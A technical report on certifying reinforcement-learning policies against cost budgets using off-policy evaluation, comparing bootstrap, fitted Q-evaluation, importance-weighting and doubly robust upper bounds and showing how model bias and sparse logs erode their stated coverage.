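# Pessimistic upper bounds on policy cost from model ensembles, uncertainty penalties and doubly robust intervals

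## What does an upper bound on a policy's cost promise?

Off-policy evaluation estimates how a decision rule would perform, using records that a different rule produced. It matters when a live trial of the new rule would be expensive or dangerous, as with a drug-dosing schedule or a driving controller. When the evaluator is estimating harm, an estimate alone is of limited use, because one with symmetric errors falls below the true value about half the time. The evaluator therefore adds a margin to get an upper bound on cost, a number that should be at or above the true expected harm with, say, 95% probability.

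### Policies, costs and budgets

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. At each time step t the environment is in a state sₜ, an agent takes an action aₜ, and the environment moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. A policy π is a rule that assigns probabilities to the actions available in each state. A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost function c, separate from any reward, and a limit on how much cost may build up. The policy cost is the expected total

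J_c(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ],

where the expectation averages over starting states, the policy's random choices and the environment's random transitions. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later costs count for less (γ = 1 gives the plain total for an episode of finite length). The policy is acceptable if J_c(π) is no larger than the cost budget.

Designers choose what c measures. Berducci and Grosu (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, set c to 1 when a step violates a safety requirement and to 0 otherwise, and end the episode at a violation, so the policy cost is a time-discounted probability of failure. Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, use a benchmark of simulated robots. The cost budget per episode is 20 for tasks with a speed limit and 25 for navigation tasks. In one navigation task, a policy that imitated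 all the logged behaviour had an average cost of about 77.

J_c is a mean, so it can be low even when some episodes have a high cost. A policy with a cost of zero in nine episodes out of ten and 200 in the tenth has a policy cost of 20, which is within a budget of 25.

The evaluator has a fixed set of logged transitions, each with a state, an action, the cost and the next state. The policy that collected them is the logging policy, and the one under evaluation is the target policy. *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (Le, Voloshin and Yue, 2019) points out that certifying a constraint for sequential decisions is itself an off-policy evaluation problem, whereas a classifier can be checked by running the data through it. A new policy takes new actions, which lead to states that the logs may hardly contain. The logging policies may also have violated the constraints.

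### The certification rule

The rule is to compute an upper bound U from the data and accept the target policy if U is within the budget. Berducci and Grosu use this condition to decide whether to release a new policy. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh give the corresponding guarantee for rewards. The user picks a performance floor and a probability δ, and the algorithm returns a policy below the floor with probability at most δ.

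A policy whose true cost J_c exceeds the budget is accepted only if U ≤ budget < J_c, which means the upper bound U has failed. If the bound fails with probability at most δ, then an over-budget policy is accepted with probability at most δ.

Suppose a policy's estimated cost is 20, with a standard error of 2 (the standard deviation of the estimate across repeated datasets), and the budget is 25. A standard normal variable falls below 1.645 with probability 95%, so the 95% upper bound is 20 + 1.645 × 2 = 23.3, and the policy passes. The policy still passes at 99%, where the bound is 24.7, but fails at 99.5%, where the bound is 25.2.

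### Four ways to get the estimate

The most direct way to estimate a policy's cost is to learn a simulator. This model-based method fits the transition probabilities to the logged data, runs the target policy many times in the fitted model, and averages the cost. If the model generalises well, the estimate varies little from dataset to dataset, but errors in the model directly affect the estimate.

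Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE), which Le and colleagues introduced for checking constraints, needs no simulator. It learns a Q-function, Q(s, a), the expected future cost of taking action a in state s and following the target policy afterwards. FQE starts from an arbitrary Q₀. At each iteration k, it computes a target y = c + γQₖ₋₁(s′, π(s′)) for every logged transition, which is the observed cost plus the current discounted estimate of later costs under the target policy. It then fits Qₖ to these targets by ordinary regression. The estimate of J_c is the average of the final Q-function over starting states, with actions chosen by the target policy.

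Importance weighting estimates a policy's cost without a model or a Q-function. It multiplies the total cost of each logged episode by the ratio of the probabilities that the target and logging policies give to the actions taken, and averages the results. The environment's unknown transition probabilities cancel out of that ratio. The average is unbiased if the logging policy gives some probability to every action that the target policy might take. But the ratio is a product over all the steps in an episode, so it can become very large. If the target policy is twice as likely as the logging policy to take each of 20 actions, the episode's cost is multiplied by about a million. In a 20-step task in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (2015), Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh found that weighted returns averaged 0.191 across 100,000 episodes, while the largest was about 316 and the theoretical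 maximum was about 10^9.4. Dividing by the sum of the weights limits the effect of large weights but introduces a bias. Hanna, Stone and Niekum (2016), in *Bootstrapping with Models*, note that such an estimate starts at the value of the logging policy and moves towards that of the target policy only as data accumulate. This bias makes the cost estimate too low when the logging policy has the lower cost.

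A doubly robust estimate combines the approaches by adding the prediction of a Q-function or model to an importance-weighted average of that prediction's errors on the logged data. Jiang and Li extended the idea from one-step problems to sequential ones in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015), aiming for the low variance of regression without its bias. The estimate is consistent, meaning it converges to the true value as data grow, if either the Q-function or the weights are consistent.

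None of the four is best in every setting. Voloshin, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, compared 33 methods in eight environments and found that no method was consistently best. Every method did worse over long horizons, especially weighting. Regression methods had an advantage when the two policies differed greatly and data were scarce. The doubly robust family had an advantage when the function class was badly misspecified.

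### Stated coverage and actual coverage

An upper bound computed from logged data depends on which logs were collected. Its stated coverage is the probability attached to it, such as 95%. Its actual coverage is the share of repeated datasets in which the bound is at or above the true policy cost. Researchers can't measure actual coverage from a single dataset, so they measure it in simulators. Hanna and colleagues ran a target policy a million times to learn its true value. They then drew 400 datasets of each size in one task and 100 of each size in another, computed a bound from each dataset, and counted how many bounds failed. A 95% method should fail in about 20 of 400 datasets.

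Reinforcement learning theorists also use "coverage" to mean how well the logged data match the states and actions that a policy needs, as in Steier (2025), *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*. This report calls this data support to distinguish it from the hit rate of a bound. A bound can have a poor hit rate even on data with excellent support.

An upper bound fails only when it is lower than the true cost. All of the 5% permitted error is therefore on one side, which is why the multiplier is 1.645 rather than the 1.96 of a two-sided 95% interval. High coverage alone is easy to achieve. The largest possible cost of an episode is a bound with 100% coverage, but it is almost never low enough to certify a policy.

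Some bounds guarantee their stated coverage at every sample size. They rest on concentration inequalities, which limit how far an average is likely to be from its expectation, using little more than the range of the data. Importance weights make that range enormous. On the 100,000 episodes above, Thomas and colleagues computed 95% lower bounds on a return that lies between 0 and 1. A standard inequality, Chernoff-Hoeffding, gave −5,831,000, while one they designed for heavy-tailed weights gave 0.154. Even with the tighter bound, it took about two million episodes to show that a new advertising policy improved on the old one.

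Most methods in use rely on an approximation to get a tighter bound. Berducci and Grosu use a Student's t bound, which assumes that the average of the weighted costs is close to normally distributed. Hanna and colleagues call bootstrap bounds "semi-safe" because their error rate only approximates the permitted rate and can exceed it.

An upper bound may seem to guarantee more than it does, even when it achieves its stated coverage. Haroon and Fleming point out that their guarantee limits the joint probability of issuing a certificate and being wrong, but not the probability of being wrong given that a certificate was issued. Their certificate applies to the share of unsafe episodes in a training set rather than to a policy's cost, but the certification rule has the same limitation. Suppose 100 candidate policies each get their own dataset. If 90 are over budget and each has a 5% chance of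 passing, and half of the 10 good ones pass, then on average 4.5 bad policies pass alongside five good ones.

### Turning a reward bound into a cost bound

Most of this literature bounds reward from below. If we define the reward as r = −c, the policy's value is V = −J_c, so a lower bound L ≤ V that holds with probability 95% gives an upper bound on cost, J_c ≤ −L, with the same probability. The method needs no other change, provided it does not depend on the sign of the reward.

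Some bounds remain valid even when the logging policy could never produce some of the episodes that the target policy would. Thomas and colleagues' lower bound does so because they rescale returns to lie between 0 and 1. The missing episodes contribute zero to the weighted average, which lowers the estimate of a non-negative return and so keeps the lower bound valid. Averaging non-negative costs in the same way also lowers the estimate, so an upper bound on cost could fall below the true cost.

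The remedy is to convert each cost into a non-negative reward first, by subtracting it from the maximum possible cost. Suppose costs run from 0 to 100, and 10% of the target policy's episodes lie outside the support of the logs. Those episodes cost 60 on average and the others cost 10, so the true policy cost is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 60 = 15. Weighting the costs directly gives 9 in expectation. Weighting the converted rewards gives 0.9 × 90 = 81, which corresponds to a cost of 100 − 81 = 19. This estimate is higher because the conversion in effect assigns the maximum cost to unseen episodes, which direct weighting counts as zero.

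### Three sources of error

Sampling noise is the error that comes from having finitely many episodes. The standard error measures its typical size, which shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of episodes.

Misspecification bias is the error that remains even with unlimited data because the model class does not contain the truth. If a robot's braking distance grows with the square of its speed and the model is linear in speed, the line can be estimated more precisely with more logs, but it will still be wrong. Hanna and colleagues describe the error in the model-based case as tending to a non-zero constant as the dataset grows. FQE has the same weakness. Kallus and Uehara write in *Double Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes* (2019) that an estimate relying on the Q-function alone is inconsistent whenever the Q-function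 is.

The third problem is that the logs may contain no example of an action in some state, so the estimate has to rely on an assumption about what that action would do. For one test task, Hanna and colleagues built models in which an untried action leaves the agent where it is. That assumption was cautious because every step carried a penalty, which made standing still look bad. With a safety cost that is zero in most states, the same assumption would make untried actions look harmless.

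Most intervals measure only sampling noise. A standard error describes how the estimate would vary if the same logging policy collected new datasets and the same estimator were applied to each. A bootstrap imitates this by resampling the logs. Every resampled dataset lacks the actions that the original lacked, and every refit uses the same model class, so errors from missing actions and a misspecified model recur in each replicate and add little or nothing to the spread. Steier writes of misspecification that "the bias does not manifest as uncertainty" where the data are plentiful. Kaplan and Liu (2025) explain in *Confidence intervals for intentionally biased estimators* that an interval built from a biased estimate and its own standard error contains the estimator's mean, rather than the true value, with the stated probability.

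### How much coverage a bias destroys

The loss is easy to calculate. Suppose the estimate is normally distributed around J_c − b, so that on average it is too low by b, with standard error SE. The bound is the estimate plus 1.645 SE. It holds when

estimate + 1.645 SE ≥ J_c.

Subtract the estimator's mean, J_c − b, from both sides and divide by SE. With Z for the standardised estimate, the condition becomes Z ≥ b/SE − 1.645. Since Z is standard normal, this has probability

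actual coverage = Φ(1.645 − b/SE),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. With no bias this is 95%. A bias of one standard error brings it to 74%, and a bias of two brings it to 36%.

In the worked example, one standard error is 2 units of cost. If the method underestimates the cost by that much on average, the procedure that produced the "95%" bound of 23.3 will give a bound below the true cost about one time in four, and this can't be detected from the output.

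The lecture notes *Bias and Coverage* derive the coverage of the two-sided interval, which falls to 83% and 48% at the same biases. The one-sided upper bound loses more coverage because its margin is smaller. But it gains coverage when the estimate is too high, reaching 99.6% for an overestimate of one standard error, whereas a two-sided interval loses coverage when the estimate errs in either direction.

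The formula depends on b and SE only through the ratio b/SE. More data increase this ratio, because they shrink SE but don't reduce misspecification bias. Suppose the standard error is 40/√n for n logged episodes and the bias stays at 2. The last column of the table is for a policy with a true cost of 26, which should fail a budget of 25.

| Logged episodes | SE | b/SE | Actual coverage of the "95%" bound | Chance that the over-budget policy passes |
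|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 0.5 | 87% | 8% |
| 400 | 2 | 1 | 74% | 13% |
| 1,600 | 1 | 2 | 36% | 26% |
| 6,400 | 0.5 | 4 | 1% | 64% |

With an unbiased estimate, this policy would pass less than once in a thousand tries at 6,400 episodes. The biased estimate converges to 24, and with enough data the policy passes every time. Larger samples help when the model class contains the truth. In the small tabular problems of *Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (2026), where the model can represent any table of transition probabilities, off-policy coverage rose towards its stated level as the sample grew.

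If the bias is known to be at most B, adding B to the margin restores the 95% coverage, but B is hard to find. Kaplan and Liu regard estimating a bias as often infeasible or unreliable, so they design intervals that don't require it. Their intervals instead use the standard error of a second, unbiased estimator. In off-policy evaluation, the natural candidate for that estimator is importance weighting, with its million-fold weights.

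## How do resampled learned models produce a bound, and does it hold?

A simulator learned from logged data gives a single estimate of a policy's cost. To turn that estimate into an upper bound, the evaluator needs to know how much it would have changed if the logging policy had collected different episodes. Hanna and colleagues estimate this with a bootstrap, in which they resample the logged episodes, relearn the simulator from each resample, and measure the spread of the estimates. They describe the method for lower bounds on reward, but Hanna (2019), in *Data Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Off-policy and Simulated Data*, notes that it applies equally to upper bounds.

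### Resample, refit, simulate, sort

For a cost, the procedure is as follows.

1. Draw n episodes at random, with replacement, from the n logged episodes. Some appear more than once, and about 37% don't appear at all.
2. Fit a new model to the resampled episodes, including its transition probabilities and its distribution of starting states.
3. Run the target policy many times in this model and average the total cost.
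4. Repeat the first three steps B times.
5. Sort the B estimates. For a 95% upper bound, take the value that only 5% of them exceed. Hanna and colleagues used B = 2,000, for which this is about the 100th-largest estimate.

Suppose a car brakes on a wet road in 100 logged episodes and skids in 10 of them. A skid costs 50 and nothing else has a cost. The fitted model predicts a skid 10% of the time, so the estimated policy cost is 5. The number of skids varies between resamples, and just under 5% of resamples contain more than 15. The upper bound is therefore 15 × 50/100 = 7.5.

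The method uses no importance weights, so it suits two situations where weighting fails. If the target policy is deterministic, an episode's weight drops to zero as soon as the logged action differs from the one the target would take. If the logging policy is unknown, as with medical records that don't say how doctors chose treatments, the weights can't be computed. Hanna and colleagues recommend the model-based bootstrap for deterministic target policies and say it may be the only option when the logging policy is unknown.

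### Why the theoretical bias bound is too large to add

The spread of the estimates does not measure model bias, which can come from guesses about untried actions or from misspecification. In the braking example, suppose the target policy brakes harder than the logging policy did, and the model does not include braking force. If hard braking causes a skid 20% of the time, the true policy cost is 10. Every refitted model still gives an estimate near 5, and the bound stays at 7.5. More episodes from the same logging policy would narrow the spread and lower the bound towards 5, further from the true cost.

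One remedy would be to add an allowance for the bias. Hanna and colleagues derive an upper limit on it, which for costs reads

|Ĵ_c − J_c| ≤ 2√2 · L · c_max · √D.

Here Ĵ_c is the model's estimate, L is the number of steps in an episode and c_max is the largest cost of a single step. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the distributions of episodes that the target policy would produce in the real environment and in the model. It is zero when the two distributions match, and it grows as the model assigns lower probabilities to episodes that occur in the real environment.

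The proof first bounds the error by the largest possible episode cost, L · c_max, multiplied by the sum of the differences between true and modelled episode probabilities. It then uses Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, to bound that sum in terms of √D.

The first step makes the limit loose because it treats every mismatch in probability as if it involved the most expensive possible episode. In a 100-step task where each step independently costs 1 with probability 1%, the true policy cost is 1. A model that puts the probability at 0.86% estimates the cost at 0.86, an error of 0.14, but the theorem's limit on that error is about 30. Adding that limit to the estimate would put the policy over a budget of 25. Once D passes one-eighth, the limit is larger than L · c_max and is therefore uninformative.

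Hanna and colleagues therefore leave the limit out of their bound and use the theorem to diagnose a bad model. D depends on how well the model predicts transitions along the target policy's path. An evaluator can approximate this with the prediction error on held-out logged episodes, importance-weighted towards the target policy. If the weighted error is high, Hanna and colleagues advise using another method. This check needs a known logging policy and a target policy that isn't deterministic, so it can't be used where the model-based bootstrap is most needed.

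Another approach is to measure the bias directly. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) run a robot policy in a small number of real environments and in simulated copies of them. They add the average difference between real and simulated scores to the average from a much larger set of simulations. The resulting intervals hold at any sample size if scores are bounded and the environments are independent draws, and the method needed 20–25% fewer hardware trials. But it requires running the target policy on real hardware, which off-policy evaluation is meant to avoid.

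### Mountain Car and CliffWorld

Hanna and colleagues tested the bootstrap on two tasks. One was Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car must reverse up one hill to gain enough speed to climb another. Each step costs 1 until the car reaches the goal, so the policy cost is the expected number of steps. The logging policy acted at random, and the target policy reached the goal in about 35 steps. The model was a table of transition probabilities for each state and action, and could not generalise between them.

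In CliffWorld, a point mass moves between cliffs towards a goal. It receives penalties for its distance from the goal and the size of its accelerations, and a large penalty for falling. The target policy was a hand-coded controller with some random noise, and the logging policy was the same controller with more noise. The true dynamics were linear. Hanna and colleagues fitted a linear model, which could match them, and a polynomial model, which could not because it included the square and cube of each state variable but not the variable itself.

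They computed 95% bounds by bootstrapping a model-based estimate, a weighted doubly robust estimate, and four importance-weighting estimates. They used 400 datasets of each size for Mountain Car and 100 for CliffWorld.

In Mountain Car, the model-based and doubly robust bootstraps gave about the same average bound, and both approached the true value with less data than the importance-weighting methods. Both failed much less often than the permitted 5%, although any of the methods could exceed 5% with only two trajectories. On small datasets, the best importance-weighting estimator, which weights each step's reward separately and normalises the weights, gave a tighter bound than the model-based bootstrap, because the model's cautious assumption about untried actions made the target policy look slower than it was. As the logged data filled in more of the model's table, the model-based bootstrap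 came to give the tighter bound.

The polynomial model was wrong for CliffWorld, and its bound soon stopped tightening with more data and stayed too loose. The model also hurt the doubly robust bootstrap, which did worse than the best weighting estimator until the datasets became large. Error rates were again near or below the permitted 5%.

These error rates are less reassuring than they look, because in both tasks the known model bias made the policy look worse than it was, which is the safe direction. The polynomial model could instead have made the policy look better than it was, a kind of bias that Hanna and colleagues describe as more dangerous. The bootstrap does not determine the direction of the bias, and if the model underestimated cost by a fixed amount, the bound would fail more often as data accumulated.

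The measurements are also fairly coarse. With 100 repetitions, an observed error rate near 5% has a standard error of about two percentage points, so a method with a true error rate of 8% could easily have shown 5%. Hanna and colleagues left failed bounds out of the average bound they plotted, so that those failures would not make a method look tight.

### Generating new logs from the fitted model

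In *Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Li, Wu and Jing generate new episodes, whereas resampling whole episodes can only reuse the logged ones. They estimate transition probabilities from counts, separately for each time step, and draw costs from those observed for each transition. They then run the logging policy in this fitted model to produce a synthetic dataset with as many episodes as the original.

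The bootstrap simulates the logging policy even though the target policy is the one being evaluated. It is meant to imitate how the estimate was produced, and the logging policy collected the real data. Running the target policy in the fitted model would show how estimates vary when the target policy collects its own data, which is an easier problem.

Wang and colleagues estimate the target policy's cost from each synthetic dataset exactly as they did from the real one. In the tabular case, their estimator is the same as fitted Q-evaluation. The true cost for the synthetic data is known, because it is the target policy's cost in the fitted model. Subtracting this cost from each synthetic estimate gives a set of errors to use in place of the unknown error of the real estimate.

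Generating episodes also lets the method use incomplete logs. If one fragment goes from state A to B and another from B to C, the fitted model can generate an episode from A through B to C.

The main assumption is that, at every time step, the logging policy has a positive probability of reaching each state and action that the target policy could reach. Under this assumption, Wang and colleagues prove that the synthetic errors, scaled by √n, converge to the same normal distribution as the real error. The interval's coverage therefore converges to its stated level. The theorem is asymptotic, so it doesn't establish how many episodes are enough.

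The variance of that limiting distribution gives an idea of when convergence will be slow:

σ² = Σₕ E_log[ (d_target / d_log)² · Var(cost + later cost | s, a) ].

The sum runs over time steps h, and the expectation is over the logging policy's visits. The fraction is the density ratio, the target policy's probability of being in that state and taking that action divided by the logging policy's. If the target policy takes some action at a given step in half of its episodes and the logging policy does so in 1%, the density ratio is 50 and its square is 2,500.

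The assumption holds in this example because 1% is positive. But there is a 61% chance (0.99⁵⁰) that 50 logged episodes never include the action. The fitted model then contains no information about the action's effect, and neither does any dataset generated from it. If the logs include the action once, the model assigns probability 1 to the outcome observed that time. That outcome then never varies across the synthetic datasets, even though the evaluator knows very little about what the action does.

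### Coverage in Cliff-walking

Wang and colleagues tested the method on a grid in which an agent walks to a goal beside a cliff. Falling costs 50 and ends the episode, and every other move costs 1. The agent's moves are noisy. The target policy was close to optimal, and the logging policy was a version of it that sometimes acted at random. The table gives the share of two-sided 95% intervals that contained the true value, and their average width.

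| Logged episodes | Generated episodes: coverage | Average width | Resampled whole episodes: coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 72% | 687 | 93% | 944 |
| 100 | 86% | 96 | 99% | 67 |
| 200 | 88% | 5.6 | 94% | 5.6 |
| 500 | 95% | 3.5 | 93% | 3.5 |
| 1,000 | 94% | 2.5 | 94% | 2.5 |

Each coverage figure comes from 100 repetitions, so a true rate of 95% would usually show up as a figure within about two points of that. The differences between 93%, 94% and 95% mean little, but 72% and 86% are far too low to be chance. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the poor coverage and emphasise that their intervals are shorter. But at 100 episodes and the 95% level, their intervals were wider on average than those from whole episodes and still covered the truth less often.

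The difference between the two policies caused most of these problems. When the target policy had collected the data itself, the same method had 94% coverage with 50 episodes, at an average interval width of 10, and 89% coverage with 10 episodes. In a second environment, which had two states and a milder difference between policies, off-policy coverage was 89% with 50 episodes and between 92% and 95% with 100 or more.

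Each interval used only 100 synthetic or resampled datasets, so its ends depended on the two or three most extreme values on each side. This added noise that Hanna and colleagues largely avoided by using 2,000 datasets.

### What is an interval 940 wide worth?

In a task where a fall adds 50 to the cost, an interval that extends 470 on either side of the estimate is useless for certification. Its upper end would usually be a correct bound, but no policy would pass because the bound would exceed any sensible budget.

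The intervals behind this average probably vary greatly in width, though. In a separate run with 50 episodes, Wang and colleagues compared bootstrap estimates of the estimator's variance with the true variance. For whole-episode resampling, the median error was 552.9, and half of the errors lay between 551.8 and 554.1. Such large and similar errors suggest that most datasets gave a variance estimate close to zero, while a few extreme datasets accounted for nearly all of the true variance. The interval widths may follow the same pattern. For example, ninety intervals of width 10 and ten of width 9,350 would average 944.

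The evaluator would then usually see a narrow interval, with no warning that this dataset might be one of the misleading ones.

A very wide interval can even certify a policy, depending on how the evaluator builds it. Hanna and colleagues take the upper bound directly from the sorted estimates, which is called a percentile interval. Wang and colleagues subtract the bootstrap errors from the original estimate, which is often called a pivot interval. For a cost, the upper end of a pivot interval is

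U = 2Ĵ_c − (a low quantile of the bootstrap estimates).

Suppose the budget is 25, the original estimate is 20, and the bootstrap estimates run from 16 at the low quantile to 900 at the high one. The percentile interval is 16 to 900, so the policy fails because the upper end exceeds the budget. The pivot interval is −860 to 24, so the policy passes. This interval is just as wide, but nearly all of it covers negative costs. Since costs can't be negative, the upper end of a pivot interval can never be more than twice the original estimate.

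The pivot form reflects the bootstrap errors around the estimate, which has a theoretical justification. If the bootstrap estimates tend to be too high, the real estimate probably is too, so the interval should extend further down. But this reasoning assumes that the bootstrap errors resemble the real ones, and a long tail of estimates near 900 suggests there is too little data to rely on that assumption.

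The published coverage doesn't show how often such an upper bound fails, because it combines misses on both sides of the interval. With 50 episodes, the generated-episode intervals missed the true cost 28 times in 100. An upper bound meant to fail 2.5% of the time could therefore have failed anywhere from 0% of the time, if the true cost was below the interval in every miss, to 28%, if it was always above. A test for safety costs would need to report the two kinds of miss separately.

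### When the logs rarely reach the states that matter

Su, Banerjee and Klabjan (2026), in *Model-based Bootstrap of Controlled Markov Chains*, compare the percentile and pivot forms with ten times as many repetitions. They also generate synthetic logs from a fitted model, but estimate the logging policy from the data as well. Their consistency proof allows the logging policy to change over time or depend on earlier events, but requires every state and action to keep appearing in the logs, including those the target policy never uses.

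The test task, RiverSwim, has six states in a row. Swimming left at the near end earns 1, and swimming right at the far end earns 10, but the current makes the far end hard to reach. The logging policy tries to swim right 80% of the time, and its logs came in episodes of 50 steps. The table shows the coverage of 95% intervals for an identical target policy that starts from the near end. The last column gives the coverage of an interval based on a normal approximation.

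| Logged steps | Generated, percentile | Generated, pivot | Whole episodes, percentile | Normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 43% | 43% | 0% | 41% |
| 100 | 67% | 65% | 49% | 65% |
| 500 | 96% | 89% | 90% | 92% |
| 1,000 | 94% | 90% | 92% | 92% |

With 1,000 repetitions, these figures have a standard error of at most 1.6 percentage points. The percentile form reached the stated level by 500 steps, but the pivot form was still about five points short at 1,000 steps. Whole-episode resampling had zero coverage with 50 steps because the logs held only one episode, so every resample was identical and the interval had no width.

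The top two rows suggest why the other methods did badly with little data. Coverage was 43% with one episode and 67% with two. If an episode has a 43% chance of containing some essential experience, at least one of two episodes will contain it 1 − 0.57² = 68% of the time. The results are therefore consistent with an interval that held when the logs contained that experience, most likely a visit to the far end, and failed otherwise. The target and logging policies were identical here, so matching them does not prevent the problem.

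Coverage was much better when the far end mattered less. For a target policy that chose left or right with equal probability, the percentile interval contained the true value 90% of the time with 50 steps when the policy started at the near end. When it started at the far end, the interval contained the true value 23% of the time with 50 steps, 36% with 100 and 90% with 500.

Like Hanna and colleagues, Su and colleagues assume that an untried action changes nothing, so the simulated swimmer stays in place. If the far end were a hazard costing 10 per step instead of a reward, and the swimmer never reached it in the logs, the fitted model could keep the simulated swimmer from reaching it too. Every synthetic dataset would then omit the hazard, and the upper bound would be low and very precise.

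## When does bootstrapping fitted Q-evaluation give correct intervals?

Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) predicts only the expected future cost, not the whole next state as a simulator does, so it can use any regression method, from a lookup table to a neural network. With a lookup table, it gives the same estimate as a fitted simulator and misses the same hazards that are absent from the logs. Other methods can generalise to states outside the logs, but the interval is then only as reliable as that generalisation.

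### From Q-functions to an upper bound

For episodes with a fixed number of steps, FQE works backwards from the end, where no cost remains. At each step h, it fits Qₕ by regression to the target

y = c + Σ π(a′ | s′) Qₕ₊₁(s′, a′),

where the sum runs over the actions a′ available in the next state. As before, the estimate Ĵ_c is the average of Q₁ over starting states.

The bootstrap resamples the logs many times, reruns FQE on each resample, and subtracts the original estimate from each new one to get a set of errors. If q is the value that 5% of these errors fall below, the 95% upper bound on cost is

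U = Ĵ_c − q.

Since q is normally negative, subtracting it raises the bound. This is the pivot form described in the previous section.

Using the bootstrap errors corrects a bias that FQE has even when its function class contains the true Q-function. Suppose a robot incurs a cost of 1 for every step in a hazardous zone and leaves with probability 0.1 per step, so the true cost of entering is 10. If the logs contain 100 steps in the zone, FQE estimates the cost as 100 divided by the number of exits. Seven exits give 14.3 and thirteen give 7.7, so the overestimates are larger than the underestimates, and the estimate averages about 11. The resampled estimates are too high by a similar proportion, so subtracting their errors removes most of the bias.

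The correction is imperfect for an upper bound. In this example, the "95%" pivot bound falls below 10 whenever the logs contain 14 or more exits, which happens 12% of the time. Datasets that underestimate the cost also have a narrower spread of resampled estimates, so the margin is smallest when the estimate is furthest below the true cost. The percentile bound, taken directly from the sorted estimates, falls below 10 only 2% of the time.

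### One observation can switch the estimate

Kostrikov and Nachum (2020), in *Statistical Bootstrapping for Uncertainty Estimation in Off-Policy Evaluation*, prove that this procedure's coverage approaches its stated level for both intervals and one-sided bounds. They assume that the logged transitions are independent draws, that costs are bounded, and that for some ε > 0, every state and action the target policy could visit has a probability above ε in the logging distribution. The coverage error shrinks like one over the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes about four times as much data.

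If there are finitely many states and actions, the support condition only requires every state-action pair the target policy can visit to have a nonzero probability of appearing in the logs. The condition almost never holds in continuous problems, because at most 1/ε pairs can each have a probability above ε, and a robot arm can visit infinitely many.

Theorists often make the weaker assumption that the density ratio has an upper limit. Kostrikov and Nachum show that this is not enough for their proof. In their counterexample, the first step leads to one of infinitely many states, and the probability of the nth is proportional to 1/n². The target and logging policies are identical, so the density ratio is 1 everywhere. But any finite log misses some of the rare states, and the estimator uses a prior guess for those.

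The problem is that the estimate jumps when data replace the prior guess. Suppose the target policy takes a certain action in 20% of episodes, and the action costs 100 half of the time. The action then adds 10 to the policy cost. If the logs contain no example of the action and the prior guess is zero, it adds nothing to the estimate. A single logged example that cost 100 raises its contribution to 20, and later examples only adjust an average.

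A resample omits that single example about 37% of the time, and the contribution is then zero. The resampled estimates therefore form two clusters instead of a bell curve. The pivot bound on this part of the cost is 40 if the example was costly and 0 if it was harmless.

Standard proofs of bootstrap validity require the estimate to change smoothly with the data distribution, which rules out such jumps. The counterexample shows that this smoothness can fail, but it does not prove that the intervals fail, because, as Kostrikov and Nachum note, nobody knows in general which conditions are necessary for the bootstrap to work.

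### Smoothing and reward noise

One remedy is to blend the data with the prior everywhere, so that no single observation causes a switch. If f denotes a share of the logged transitions, the smoothed probability of moving to s′ is

P̂(s′ | s, a) = [ f(s, a, s′) + κ · P_prior(s′ | s, a) ] / [ f(s, a) + κ ],

and the costs get the same treatment. With κ = 0.01, a state and action that make up 1% of the logs get equal weight from the data and the prior. A pair that makes up 0.01% gets 99% of its weight from the prior.

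With this change, Kostrikov and Nachum prove that coverage approaches its stated level without any condition on data support. But the interval then covers the value of the blend. Since κ stays fixed as the logs grow, more data don't remove the difference between the blend and the true cost. A prior that assigns little or no cost to unfamiliar actions can leave the bound permanently too low, whereas one that assigns them the maximum cost errs toward a bound that is too high.

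For neural networks, Kostrikov and Nachum use weight decay, a penalty on large weights that pulls predictions towards a default set by the network's structure. They also rescale rewards to have mean zero, so the default is presumably close to the average logged reward. That default would be optimistic for a safety cost that is nearly always zero.

The other remedy addresses small samples, in which the resampled estimates usually vary less than the real estimate would. Kostrikov and Nachum include each logged transition three times: once as observed, once with a fixed amount added to its reward, and once with the same amount subtracted. The amount is a quarter of the standard deviation of the logged rewards. They then draw resamples of the original size from this enlarged dataset. This raises the overall variance of the rewards by only about 4%, but it creates variation in parts of the data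 where the logged rewards are all identical and resampling alone would produce none.

Adding noise widens the interval, so it covers the truth more often than stated. The amount that theory shows to be sufficient is too large to be useful in practice: with a discount factor of 0.99, it is about 122 times the largest possible reward. The smaller amount is based on a standard deviation computed from the logs. This is a problem for safety costs because, if no logged episode contains an incident, the standard deviation is zero, so the method adds no noise and the upper bound is zero.

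### Frozen Lake and simulated robots

Kostrikov and Nachum measured coverage in Frozen Lake, a small grid where moves have random outcomes and some end the episode before the agent reaches the goal. The target policy was close to optimal. The logging policy was the target policy with 20% random actions, which cut its value by about two-thirds.

Across 200 datasets of each size, coverage approached its stated level as the logs grew, but was far too low with fewer than 50 episodes. Reward noise largely fixed the small-sample problem and pushed coverage slightly above the stated level. Coverage was much too low or much too high for most of the alternatives, which included a doubly robust bootstrap and importance weighting with four kinds of interval.

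The continuous tests used three simulated robots: Reacher, HalfCheetah and Hopper. The target policy was nearly optimal, and the logging policy was a noisier version of it. With only 10 logged episodes, plain FQE intervals varied greatly between runs and often missed the true value, especially in Reacher. Adding reward noise improved coverage but sometimes widened the intervals. Without weight decay, some FQE intervals were so far off that they fell outside the plotted range.

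Kostrikov and Nachum also bootstrapped neural-network simulators. These diverged unless the researchers added weight decay and clipped the predicted states and rewards to the range in the logs. In HalfCheetah, these strong restrictions biased the simulator. As the theory predicts for smoothing, its intervals were stable but centred on the wrong value, and some missed the true one.

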